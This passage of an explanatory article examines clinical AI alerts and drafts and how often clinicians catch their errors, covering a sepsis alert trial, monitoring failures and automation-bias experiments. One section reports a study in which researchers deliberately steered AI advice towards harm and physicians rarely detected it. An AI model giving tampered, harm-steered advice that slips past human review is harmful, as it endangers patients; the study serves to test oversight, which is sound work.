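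| *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

The raw death rates were almost the same, so the benefit depends entirely on the adjustment. There was good reason to adjust. Most patients with visible alerts came later in the trial, during the pandemic. More of them had weak immune systems, and 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. If those patients were more likely to die, equal death rates would mean something had helped them. But no statistical model can fully separate the effect of the alerts from everything else that changed in hospitals between 2019 and 2021.

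Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* criticises the trial's conclusion for this reason, and also because the researchers counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. The article puts the raw benefit at one life per 1,000 patients, which is too generous, since the raw death rate was slightly higher among patients with visible alerts. It also blames overtreatment for the extra dialysis, emergency calls and bowel infections. That is plausible, but these results depend on the same adjustment as the mortality result, so doubts about the adjustment apply to both.

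### What the staff did with the alerts

The SCREEN alert was difficult to ignore. The nurse saw a prompt to tell the patient's medical team and record that a physician had received the message. When a physician opened the patient's file, they saw a question about whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. Answering "yes" turned the alert off for 24 hours and "no" turned it off for 12, but a physician who chose "remind me later" saw it again every time they opened the file. The nurse in charge of the ward got a sound and a message on a mobile device. Managers could see how many alerts each ward had answered and how quickly, and the wards got feedback every two weeks. Staff had training before their alerts went live.

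Nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of the patients who triggered one, and physicians for 72%. On the wards with hidden alerts, both figures were about 12%, probably because some patients later moved to wards where the alerts were visible.

Treatment changed less. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they couldn't. The share who had a lactate test within 12 hours rose from 10.3% to 14.2%, and the share who started a new antibiotic during their ward stay from 72.2% to 80.8%.

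These changes seem too small to explain the reported fall in deaths. Critical Care Reviews gives the adjusted benefit as one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 among the 29,442 patients on wards where alerts were visible. Only 4,299 of these patients triggered an alert. Among those who did, about 330 more got early fluids and about 370 more got a new antibiotic than would have at the other wards' rates. The alerts may have helped in other ways, such as by getting antibiotics to patients sooner or bringing a doctor to the bedside, but the true effect on deaths is probably smaller than 15%.

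SCREEN still gives some reason to think that the response matters as much as the software. Its rule, qSOFA, was crude, and the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* now recommend other scores, including NEWS2, over it as a single screening tool. Epic's model uses far more information, but the studies of it mostly measured how well it predicts sepsis and didn't establish what staff should do next. Nobody has tested Epic's new model with SCREEN's follow-up, so we can't tell how much of any benefit came from the alert and how much from the training and feedback.

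### A flag that became an order

Requiring staff to respond to every alert can also endanger patients. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, and the nurse in charge told Hart to start IV fluids, as protocol required.

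Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing. When the kidneys can't remove extra fluid, it may end up in the lungs. He explained this, but the nurse in charge told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much fluid.

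The woman may well have had sepsis. The mistake was to go straight from a prediction to a standard treatment without asking whether it suited her. An alert that is right one time in seven should prompt staff to examine the patient, but it is a poor reason to overrule someone who has just examined her. Hart's evidence came from the patient's body, so it was an independent check on the instruction.

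This is Hart's account, and the hospital declined to discuss the case, so it is hard to know how much harm the fluids would have done. But the pressure he describes is easy to believe. Nurses can point to the protocol if following it harms a patient, but they have to justify a refusal alone. Hart had worked at his hospital for several years, and a physician was within earshot. The nurse in San Francisco who gave the 38½ tablets was new and afraid of looking foolish.

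Having to respond to alerts also takes staff away from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to assess every alert, even if that means leaving patients they already know are at high risk.

### When no alarm sounds

When no alert appears, the patient may be well, but the alert may also have missed the illness, as it does for 4 of the 20 patients with sepsis in the worked example, or someone may have muted it. Sometimes the software lacks the data it needs. In SCREEN, staff recorded vital signs every four hours and alertness every 12, so a patient could deteriorate for hours before the rule had new measurements to use. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its new model's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count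 yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, so they had no reliable score before they became ill.

The monitoring equipment can also fail. Jabin's *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* describes two such failures in a heart intensive care unit on 18 January 2026. The unit's central monitoring system, which collects readings from many patients in one place, lost its connection to the server at about 11 am and again at about 1 pm. During both failures, it neither showed live readings nor stored them. Nobody noticed until 4 pm, when staff tried to look back at the recordings. A specially trained colleague tried to restart the system, but it froze, and the IT department had to restart the main computer.

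Jabin found no confirmed harm, but the failure had erased the data that might have revealed any. This one incident shows how long such a failure can go unnoticed in a unit where a dangerous heart rhythm can kill within minutes, though it can't show how common such failures are. Staff at the bedside could still observe their patients, but the system gave no warning that it had lost its connection, so they had no reason to watch more closely than usual.

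The recommended measures included an automatic alert for a lost connection. In one common design, the monitoring system sends a signal every few seconds, and an alarm sounds when the signals stop. The alarm has to run on a separate device, because one that depended on the monitoring system's server would fail with it.

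## How often do clinicians catch a machine's mistakes?

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers of software's output. Hospitals often assume they are when they defend imperfect software on the grounds that a clinician reads its output before anything happens to the patient.

The share of errors that clinicians catch is hard to measure because someone has to know about the ones they missed. Researchers can check the machine's drafts against patients' records themselves, or they can plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Asking the reviewers isn't enough. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the Stanford researchers' conclusion that the omissions in their pilot's draft summaries "were identifiable during physician review", but the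 researchers had counted only the omissions that doctors identified.

The number of edits clinicians make to an AI-drafted note isn't a reliable measure of how many mistakes they catch. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often change names, doses and details of tests, but they also turn long paragraphs into lists and move text between headings. A heavily edited note can therefore still contain a serious error.

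### A trial with real patients

The best evidence from real care is a randomised trial in a children's emergency department, reported in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted in October 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to two groups. In one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. In the other, a language model on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, and a clinician reviewed it before signing. The analysis covers 117 children, 58 of whom had machine-written drafts.

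The model made the errors in this trial during ordinary use; nobody planted them. Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements it added (82%) but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it expanded wrongly (27%).

Both rates are imprecise because there were so few errors. The data are consistent with true catch rates of about 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although several errors in the same draft may have been caught or missed together.

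The clinicians caught 24 of the 44 errors in the 58 drafts and missed 20, about one for every three drafts. They edited 48 of the drafts, so they read most of them closely enough to change something.

Assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. The abbreviation result may therefore reflect busy doctors deleting invented symptoms but knowingly leaving clumsy expansions that nobody will act on. However, finding no serious discrepancies in 58 machine-drafted documents is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The trial took place at one hospital and didn't follow the children's health after they went home. Yesil also gives no catch rate for omissions, which were the most common problem in several studies of scribes and summaries.

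The pilot at the University of California, Davis had roughly 400 drafts with a potentially serious error. Physicians would miss about 70 of those errors if they caught 82%, but about 290 if they caught 27%.

A reviewer can also notice an error and fail to remove it. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?* (rationals) describes a healthy man in his twenties in London who was invited to diabetic eye screening in the summer of 2025. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI tool called Annie summarised the visit as probable angina in a patient with type 2 diabetes. The summary listed medicines and doses and gave its source as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". According to the health service, a staff member responsible for summarising records had spotted problems in the draft, but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

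The day after the letter came, the man had a routine blood test. The nurse questioned the entry, and they read the notes together. She had a great advantage over anyone with only the document, because the patient was there to tell her he didn't have diabetes.

### Flawed advice from ChatGPT

Training in how AI goes wrong doesn't reliably protect physicians from wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT as well as conventional resources. Half received suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers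 inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

Participants could choose whether to consult the suggestions, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which version each participant had received. They assessed the range of diagnoses considered, the use of evidence and the proposed next steps. Participants given error-free suggestions scored an average of 84.9%, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

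These averages probably understate the effect, because half of the suggestions in the second group were sound. If that group did as well as the first on the three unaffected cases, it chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with a planted error. The errors therefore lowered accuracy a lot, but most diagnoses were still correct, some because the physician never looked at the suggestion.

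Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, objected that wrong information from any source can mislead a doctor, including a misleading note from a colleague or a laboratory result from the wrong patient. To show that physicians defer to AI in particular, the trial would have needed a group that received the same wrong suggestions under a colleague's name.

The trial also had no group working without suggestions. The 14-point difference therefore combines any gain from good advice with any loss from bad advice. If physicians working alone would have scored halfway between the two groups, the flawed suggestions lowered their scores by only about seven points.

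Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem right about what the trial can show, but their objection matters less for patient safety. A hospital that relies on physicians to catch a machine's errors needs to know how many they miss, and it makes no difference to the patient whether they would miss a human's errors as easily. That comparison does matter when the hospital chooses a remedy. If physicians miss both kinds of error as easily, teaching them about AI is unlikely to solve the problem, which fits what happened to the 44 physicians who had been taught.

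An older American experiment did compare clinicians' accuracy with and without AI. Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure, and asked them to make a diagnosis first without AI and then with it. Some of the AI predictions were systematically biased, for instance towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased predictions lowered this to 61.7%. Bad advice can therefore leave clinicians less accurate than no advice. Explanations did little to help in this experiment. When the software showed one with its biased prediction, accuracy was 63.9%, and chance could explain the difference from 61.7%.

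Researchers at Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten real past cases with software that predicted imminent emergencies. Compared with working without the software, participants recognised emergencies better when its predictions were most accurate and worse when they were most misleading. This pattern held whether the software showed a recommendation, an explanation or both. Nearly all the participants were students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to experienced nurses, who have seen many more patients deteriorate.

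### Advice designed to cause harm

Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, reports a much harsher test from 2026. In it, 225 physicians received written cases from neurocritical care (intensive care for patients with brain injuries, strokes and similar emergencies), and the researchers deliberately steered some of the AI's advice towards a harmful choice. Physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice wasn't steered.

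Only 2 of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation, but the group still avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions. A physician can therefore reject bad advice without suspecting a fault in the software that gave it. This protects the current patient, but later patients are still exposed because nobody reports the fault or switches off the software.

The 49.4% figure is closer to an estimate of what could happen if an attacker tampered with the software, so it is a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. Someone who wants to mislead a physician will choose the error most likely to succeed, while accidental errors go in no particular direction and many are harmless or absurd.

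### A machine that gradually fails

Software that has worked well for months can become less accurate, for example because a microphone is damaged or the mix of patients changes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice. They recruited 48 people, whom they describe as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI they believed was 96% accurate.

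The researchers had written the AI's recommendations themselves and made them less accurate with each set of ten recordings. The recommendations were right for nine recordings in the first set, six in the second, five in the third, and none in the last. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, to give the participants another sign that something had gone wrong.

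The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last set was wrong, so 58% is also the catch rate. This is similar to the rates in the other experiments, but here there were only two possible answers, so guessing at random instead of listening to the heart sounds would have caught 50%.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half classified each sound first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Making people answer first, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, didn't help, although the researchers had expected it to. In the last set, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

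The 13-point gap in a single set could be due to chance, since each group had 24 participants whose scores varied widely, so it doesn't show that judging first makes people worse. The answers within the group that judged first are more informative. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, while their final answers got worse as the AI did, so many of them must have had the right answer and changed it.

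Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 5, although it had just been wrong ten times in a row. The participants weren't told the correct answers, so they could detect the errors only by relying on what they heard. They rated their skill at listening to hearts as average. In the group that judged first, confidence in their own judgements fell even though those judgements were no worse.

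The task was artificial. A doctor in a clinic could examine the patient, measure blood pressure or order a heart ultrasound, and few real systems go from nearly perfect to always wrong within 40 cases. But a slower decline might be harder to notice, and doctors in a clinic are interrupted, while the experiment took place in a quiet room.

### Extreme doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Doctors did much better in a setting that looked more like a hospital. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, choosing for each an hourly dose of fluids and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation,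 supposedly from an AI.

Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. One of the unsafe ones was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already raised. The doctors then chose their doses again and said whether they would stop the machine if it were about to give the recommended treatment by itself.

The doctors in the experiment would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's summary gives the figure as 92%, which includes cases where the doctor would have let the treatment go ahead but also asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague probably would have rejected most of those doses, but the experiment didn't test this. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, about 13 would have gone ahead if the first doctor's decision had stood, and about 6 would have gone ahead even if every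 senior colleague consulted had rejected the dose.

Several conditions made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme. Other doctors who tried out the cases for the researchers agreed with the safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time, according to the companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The participants were under no time pressure and had one patient at a time. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients, whereas Schlicker's participants had read that their AI was 96% accurate. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious definition of "unsafe" may have made the doctors look better at catching errors than they would be with subtler ones.

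Even a doctor who would stop the machine can be influenced by it. After seeing the AI's recommendation, doctors changed their own prescription for 46% of the patients. The researchers measured what share of the gap between the doctor's first dose and the AI's dose each doctor closed, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice.

The researchers also tracked where 19 of the doctors looked. The AI's screen drew an average of 960 fixations when the recommendation was unsafe, compared with 700 when it was safe. But the doctors didn't look any more at the monitor, the chart or the mannequin. They seem to have recognised the unsafe doses by comparing them with what they had already decided, without going back to the patient to work out why the AI's dose differed. That works for a wildly wrong dose but is less likely to work for one that is 30% too high, especially since the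 doctors' own first doses varied widely for the same patient.

In one of each doctor's unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to accepting it. This is only weak evidence that other sources of bad information are less persuasive than AI, because the doctors had already made their decision and a nurse has less authority over a prescription than a senior colleague. Festor and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which AI advice influenced final decisions more than human advice did. Those experiments are a more direct reply to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

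### When doctors improve on bad advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used the mistakes of a real AI system. The system's recommendations for 6,928 sepsis patients were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions, with the system's imperfect advice in one of three forms.

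Physicians who received a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Always following the advice would have led to the optimal treatment in only 31.8%. Physicians whose advice was less prescriptive and left more of the reasoning to them chose optimally in 42.9%. The researchers think that a weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment and then adapt the advice instead of simply accepting or rejecting it.

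These figures allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. The advice was less than optimal in 68.2% of decisions. If the physicians accepted every optimal recommendation, they must have reached their other optimal decisions, 24.5% of the total, by improving on poor advice. This gives a minimum catch rate of 36% (24.5 divided by 68.2). If they wrongly departed from a fifth of the optimal recommendations, the rate would be about 45%.

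So the physicians clearly did more than defer to the machine, but they may still have failed to correct most of its poor recommendations. A treatment can be less than "optimal" without endangering anyone. The comparison is also with a physician who always follows the machine's advice, so it doesn't show whether a hospital's doctors would do better with that advice or without it.

Expertise may help explain why results differ so much between studies. In a pair of experiments, 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions with an AI whose suggestions came with explanations, some of them written by a language model. When the AI was wrong, the language model's explanations made lay people less accurate but had little effect on the experienced doctors. Doctors can compare the picture with hundreds of rashes they have seen, while lay people have little to go on besides the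 explanation. Wrong suggestions misled both groups more when people saw them before forming their own opinion, which is the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues found with heart sounds.

### Correct output that reviewers reject

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every mistake, so a catch rate means little without the share of correct output that the reviewer also rejects. In the simulated intensive care unit, doctors would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 10 in every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 8 of those 10 and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Only about 3% of their stops would prevent an unsafe treatment.

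Rejecting a safe dose might be acceptable, since the doctor usually prescribes another reasonable one. But in diagnosis, rejecting a correct answer creates an error. During the first ten heart sounds, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%, so they must have overruled a correct answer in at least 9% of cases.

Suppose a machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer catches a share c of its errors but wrongly changes a share r of its correct outputs. After review, the error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r, which is lower than e only if ec is greater than (1 − e)r. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, review reduces errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes less than about 1.6% of the correct outputs. The more accurate the machine, the fewer correct outputs a reviewer can wrongly change before review does more harm than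 good, unless the errors they catch are much more serious than the ones they introduce.

A milder version of this occurs when clinicians edit AI-written documents. In a South Korean study described in JUCM, a journal for urgent care clinicians, six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 cases, both manually and by editing AI drafts. The edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for the manually written notes and 4.34 for the unedited drafts. The physicians may have cut unnecessary details, but they didn't add enough missing information to make up for the cuts.

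Review also takes time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a small trial with simulated patients at Kyoto University Hospital. Ophthalmologists who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner than colleagues who wrote their own, but the difference could be due to chance. They took longer than those colleagues to finish referral letters.

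### Which errors do clinicians catch?

The studies measured different things, so the rates in this table are only a rough guide. The figure for sepsis treatment is the minimum derived above.

| Error | Reviewers and their evidence | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme doses of fluids or vasopressor | Intensive care doctors with a mannequin, monitor and chart | 83%, or 92% with requests for a second opinion |
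| Unsupported additions to discharge documents | Clinicians in a children's emergency department | 82% |
| Wrong labels for heart sounds, when the AI was always wrong | Physicians and final-year students with a recording | 58%, where guessing would catch 50% |
| Neurocritical care advice steered towards harm | Physicians with a written case | 51% of decisions avoided the harm |
| Less than optimal sepsis treatment in complex cases | Critical care physicians | At least 36% |
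| Wrong expansions of abbreviations in discharge documents | Clinicians in a children's emergency department | 27% |

One explanation for the pattern is that clinicians catch errors that visibly conflict with the patient or the record, and miss those that fit. An emergency doctor who has just seen a child is likely to notice a symptom that the child never had. The doctors in the simulation had worked out a dose before they saw one many times larger or smaller. The London nurse's patient could contradict his own record. In contrast, a wrong expansion of an abbreviation appears where the reader expects an expansion and looks like ordinary medical language.

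Participants who judged the heart sounds before seeing the AI's recommendation faced an obvious conflict whenever they were right and the AI recommended the opposite. They often settled it in the AI's favour, so their final answers weren't nearly as good as their first ones. To catch a mistake, a reviewer therefore has to notice the conflict and also be more certain of the conflicting evidence than of the machine. A final-year student listening to a faint murmur can't be nearly as certain as an intensive care doctor who sees a large dose of a drug that raises blood pressure recommended for a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

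The abbreviations raise a different problem, because clinicians in the children's emergency department would have seen the conflict only by comparing the draft with the original notes. They could presumably have looked up those notes, and some may have written the abbreviations themselves. But a plausible error doesn't look odd enough to prompt a check, so only readers who were going to check anyway will find it.

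How visibly the AI's advice conflicted with other evidence explains much of the difference between the studies, but not all of it. The reviewers also differed in experience, available time and what they had heard about the AI's accuracy. None of these studies varied only how visible the conflict was. A direct test would give the same doctors the same wrong dose in two versions of a case, one with a chart that plainly contradicted the dose and one with a chart that contained nothing bearing on it.

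Seniority seems to make little difference. In the simulation, senior doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and junior doctors 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% of the time, compared with 28%), and once those requests were counted, they did at least as well as the senior doctors. Schlicker and colleagues also found no effect of experience, although only 11 of their participants were experienced physicians.

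A reviewer who is confident and has clear evidence of an error must still act on it. The nurse in San Francisco doubted the dose of 38½ tablets but gave it anyway. The staff member in London corrected the false summary but then saved the wrong file. A study that measures only whether reviewers notice errors would count both cases as successes.

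## Why do skilled reviewers miss errors?

The basic problem is older than medical AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers automated much of the work because they considered human operators slow and unreliable. The engineers then expected the same operators to watch the automation and take over when it failed. Bainbridge thought that removing the easy parts of the job could make the rest harder.

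If a computer can weigh more information than a person, and faster, the person can't check in real time that each decision is correct. They can only judge whether it looks acceptable. A pharmacist can recalculate a dose per kilogram in seconds, but a nurse can't recalculate a sepsis score that combines many measurements every 15 minutes, so the nurse can reject it only if it looks wrong. Reviewers who judge by appearance will tend to miss plausible errors, such as the wrongly expanded abbreviations in the children's emergency department.

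### Trusting a machine that is usually right

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* gives several reasons for automation bias. People tend to choose the option that takes the least mental effort, and they often assume that a machine analyses information better than they do. They also put in less effort when they know a machine is doing the same job.

A heavy workload makes skilled reviewers more likely to miss errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A nurse with one patient and one pump would probably check the pump often. With five patients, the nurse is likely to start with the tasks that need doing, and a pump that has worked all week doesn't seem to need checking. This is often a sensible use of time, so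 telling staff to be more careful is unlikely to change it much.

People can come to trust a machine that isn't especially accurate. PSQH reports that they are less likely to question automation once they perceive it as reliable at least 70% of the time, although few hospitals would accept a dosing program that was wrong 30% of the time.

Expecting help may also change how carefully people look. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which physicians became worse at finding breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. In another experiment it cites, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps (growths in the bowel). The AI may simply have directed their eyes to the right places, but moving their eyes less would also make an unmarked polyp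 easier to miss.

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues gave 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians a mixture of correct and incorrect AI advice and recorded them thinking aloud, to learn what they were thinking when they accepted bad advice. Wrong diagnoses often came from a superficial search for information, or from relying on beliefs about themselves or the AI instead of the patient's data. The recordings help explain how the mistakes happen, though thinking aloud may have changed how the physicians reasoned.

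### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concluded that automatic alarms must do this kind of monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. In the heart unit that lost its central monitoring in January 2026, nobody noticed for about five hours.

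Unlike monitoring an automated plant, reviewing drafts always gives the reviewer something to read, but being busy doesn't guarantee attention. A classic way to keep plant operators alert was to make them log readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A doctor can probably sign a note without noticing what it says.

Even an alert reviewer may miss errors because they are rare. In laboratory searches, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. This can be partly a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose a reviewer notices a slight oddity that is ten times as common in wrong drafts as in correct ones. If one draft in ten is wrong, this one has about a 53% chance of being wrong and is clearly worth investigating. If only one draft in 100 is wrong, the chance is about 9%, and a busy reviewer may not investigate.

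If reviewers become less watchful as a machine improves, much of the benefit could be lost. Suppose a machine writes 10,000 drafts, 5% of them contain one error each, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They miss 100 of the 500 errors. The developer then reduces the error rate to 1%, but reviewers become less watchful and catch only 40%, so they miss 60 of the 100 errors. The machine makes a fifth as many errors, but the number that get through falls by less than half.

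| Drafts with an error | Catch rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 1% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 1% | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 2% | 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |

If the error rate fell only to 2%, the less watchful reviewers would let through more errors than before. At 1%, they couldn't let through more than before, because the machine would make only 100 errors, as many as the reviewers used to miss.

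These catch rates are invented, so the calculation doesn't measure how much watchfulness really declines. But it might decline because reviewers find errors less often. If each draft takes two minutes to review, they find an error every 50 minutes with the original machine, and about every eight hours with the 1% machine and a 40% catch rate. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because developers are likely to fix the obvious ones first. That would lower the catch rate even if reviewers paid as much attention as before.

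Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that human vigilance is too unreliable for hospitals to depend on it so heavily. Wachter is the physician who investigated the overdose in San Francisco. The paper suggests designing systems to make vigilance more effective rather than giving up on it.

In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, the safety researcher Raj Ratwani cites a study in which physicians missed 75% of the errors in AI-written messages. He says people in general are bad at vigilance tasks, so the point was not to embarrass the physicians. He concludes that a human in the loop is not always a suitable safeguard.

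AI can improve the overall result even if people are poor at correcting it. In breast screening, radiologists search for something very rare, and AI helps them find it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 participants in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The AI also reduced their reading workload by 44%. The trial counted the cancers that radiologists and the AI found together, so it doesn't show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. Sánchez also reports smaller studies in which readers became much less accurate when the AI was wrong or missed a cancer.

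### Starting from the machine's answer

Doctors sometimes fix on a first impression and give too little weight to later evidence, which psychologists call anchoring. If a doctor reads the machine's diagnosis before examining the case, that diagnosis can become the first impression. AHRQ warns that a plausible suggestion from AI may make clinicians less likely to consider less common explanations, even when the evidence supports them.

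A doctor can also anchor on an existing suspicion and look less carefully at AI output that fits it. According to Jussupow and colleagues, the worst case is when the physician and the AI agree on a wrong answer, because nothing alerts the physician to a problem.

One remedy is for doctors to reach their own diagnosis first, which helped in the experiment with skin conditions but not in the one with heart sounds.

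### Too little time and too little information

AHRQ notes that time pressure also strengthens automation bias, which may be partly because disagreeing with a machine takes longer than agreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the AI's result may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but a doctor who overrides it has to document their reasons and reassure the patient, and could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right.

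In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker suggests that doctors may see agreeing with AI as less risky than overruling it, which they might have to defend. A reviewer can therefore approve a result they doubt. Looking harder at the scan wouldn't help the doctor in Toro-Tobon's example, who has already noticed the disagreement.

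More time doesn't help much if the reviewer can't see the source, because a summary doesn't show what it omits. Even with the record available, understanding a patient's situation takes time. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation can't prepare this way, and neither can a doctor who opens a draft about an unfamiliar patient between two appointments.

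Automation can also hide a growing fault. Bainbridge warns that a controller may compensate for the fault so well that nobody sees a trend until it is beyond control. For example, if the tube from an insulin pump gradually becomes blocked, the pump may try to deliver more insulin. The wearer's blood sugar stays close to normal at first, so someone who watches only that number would see no sign of the blockage. They would also need to see how much insulin the pump was trying to deliver.

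### When two checkers make the same mistake

A hospital may respond to these weaknesses by adding a second checker. For example, if two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If the second checker instead misses half of the errors that the first missed, 5% do.

Shared errors matter when a hospital uses a language model to check a clinician, or the reverse. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that hospitals should measure how often the two fail on the same cases, as well as how accurate each is. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model is wrong in 6.0%, and both are wrong in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases overall, and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases (0.095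 × 0.075). The 1.5% in the example is about twice that.

In this example, the model is wrong in 7.5% of all cases but in 16% of the cases the clinician gets wrong (1.5 divided by 9.5). Its overall accuracy therefore overstates how well it would catch the clinician's errors. It would still give the right answer in 84% of those cases, so a hospital shouldn't reject it just because its errors overlap with the clinician's.

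Reviewers and the systems they check are likely to make some of the same errors because some cases are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Amoei and colleagues, 27 independently written versions of a program each ran through a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than expected by chance. In breast screening, tumours that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI. However, a comparison using 2,133 written cases found that language models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled doctors' errors. A doctor may therefore be a better check on a language model than a second language model.

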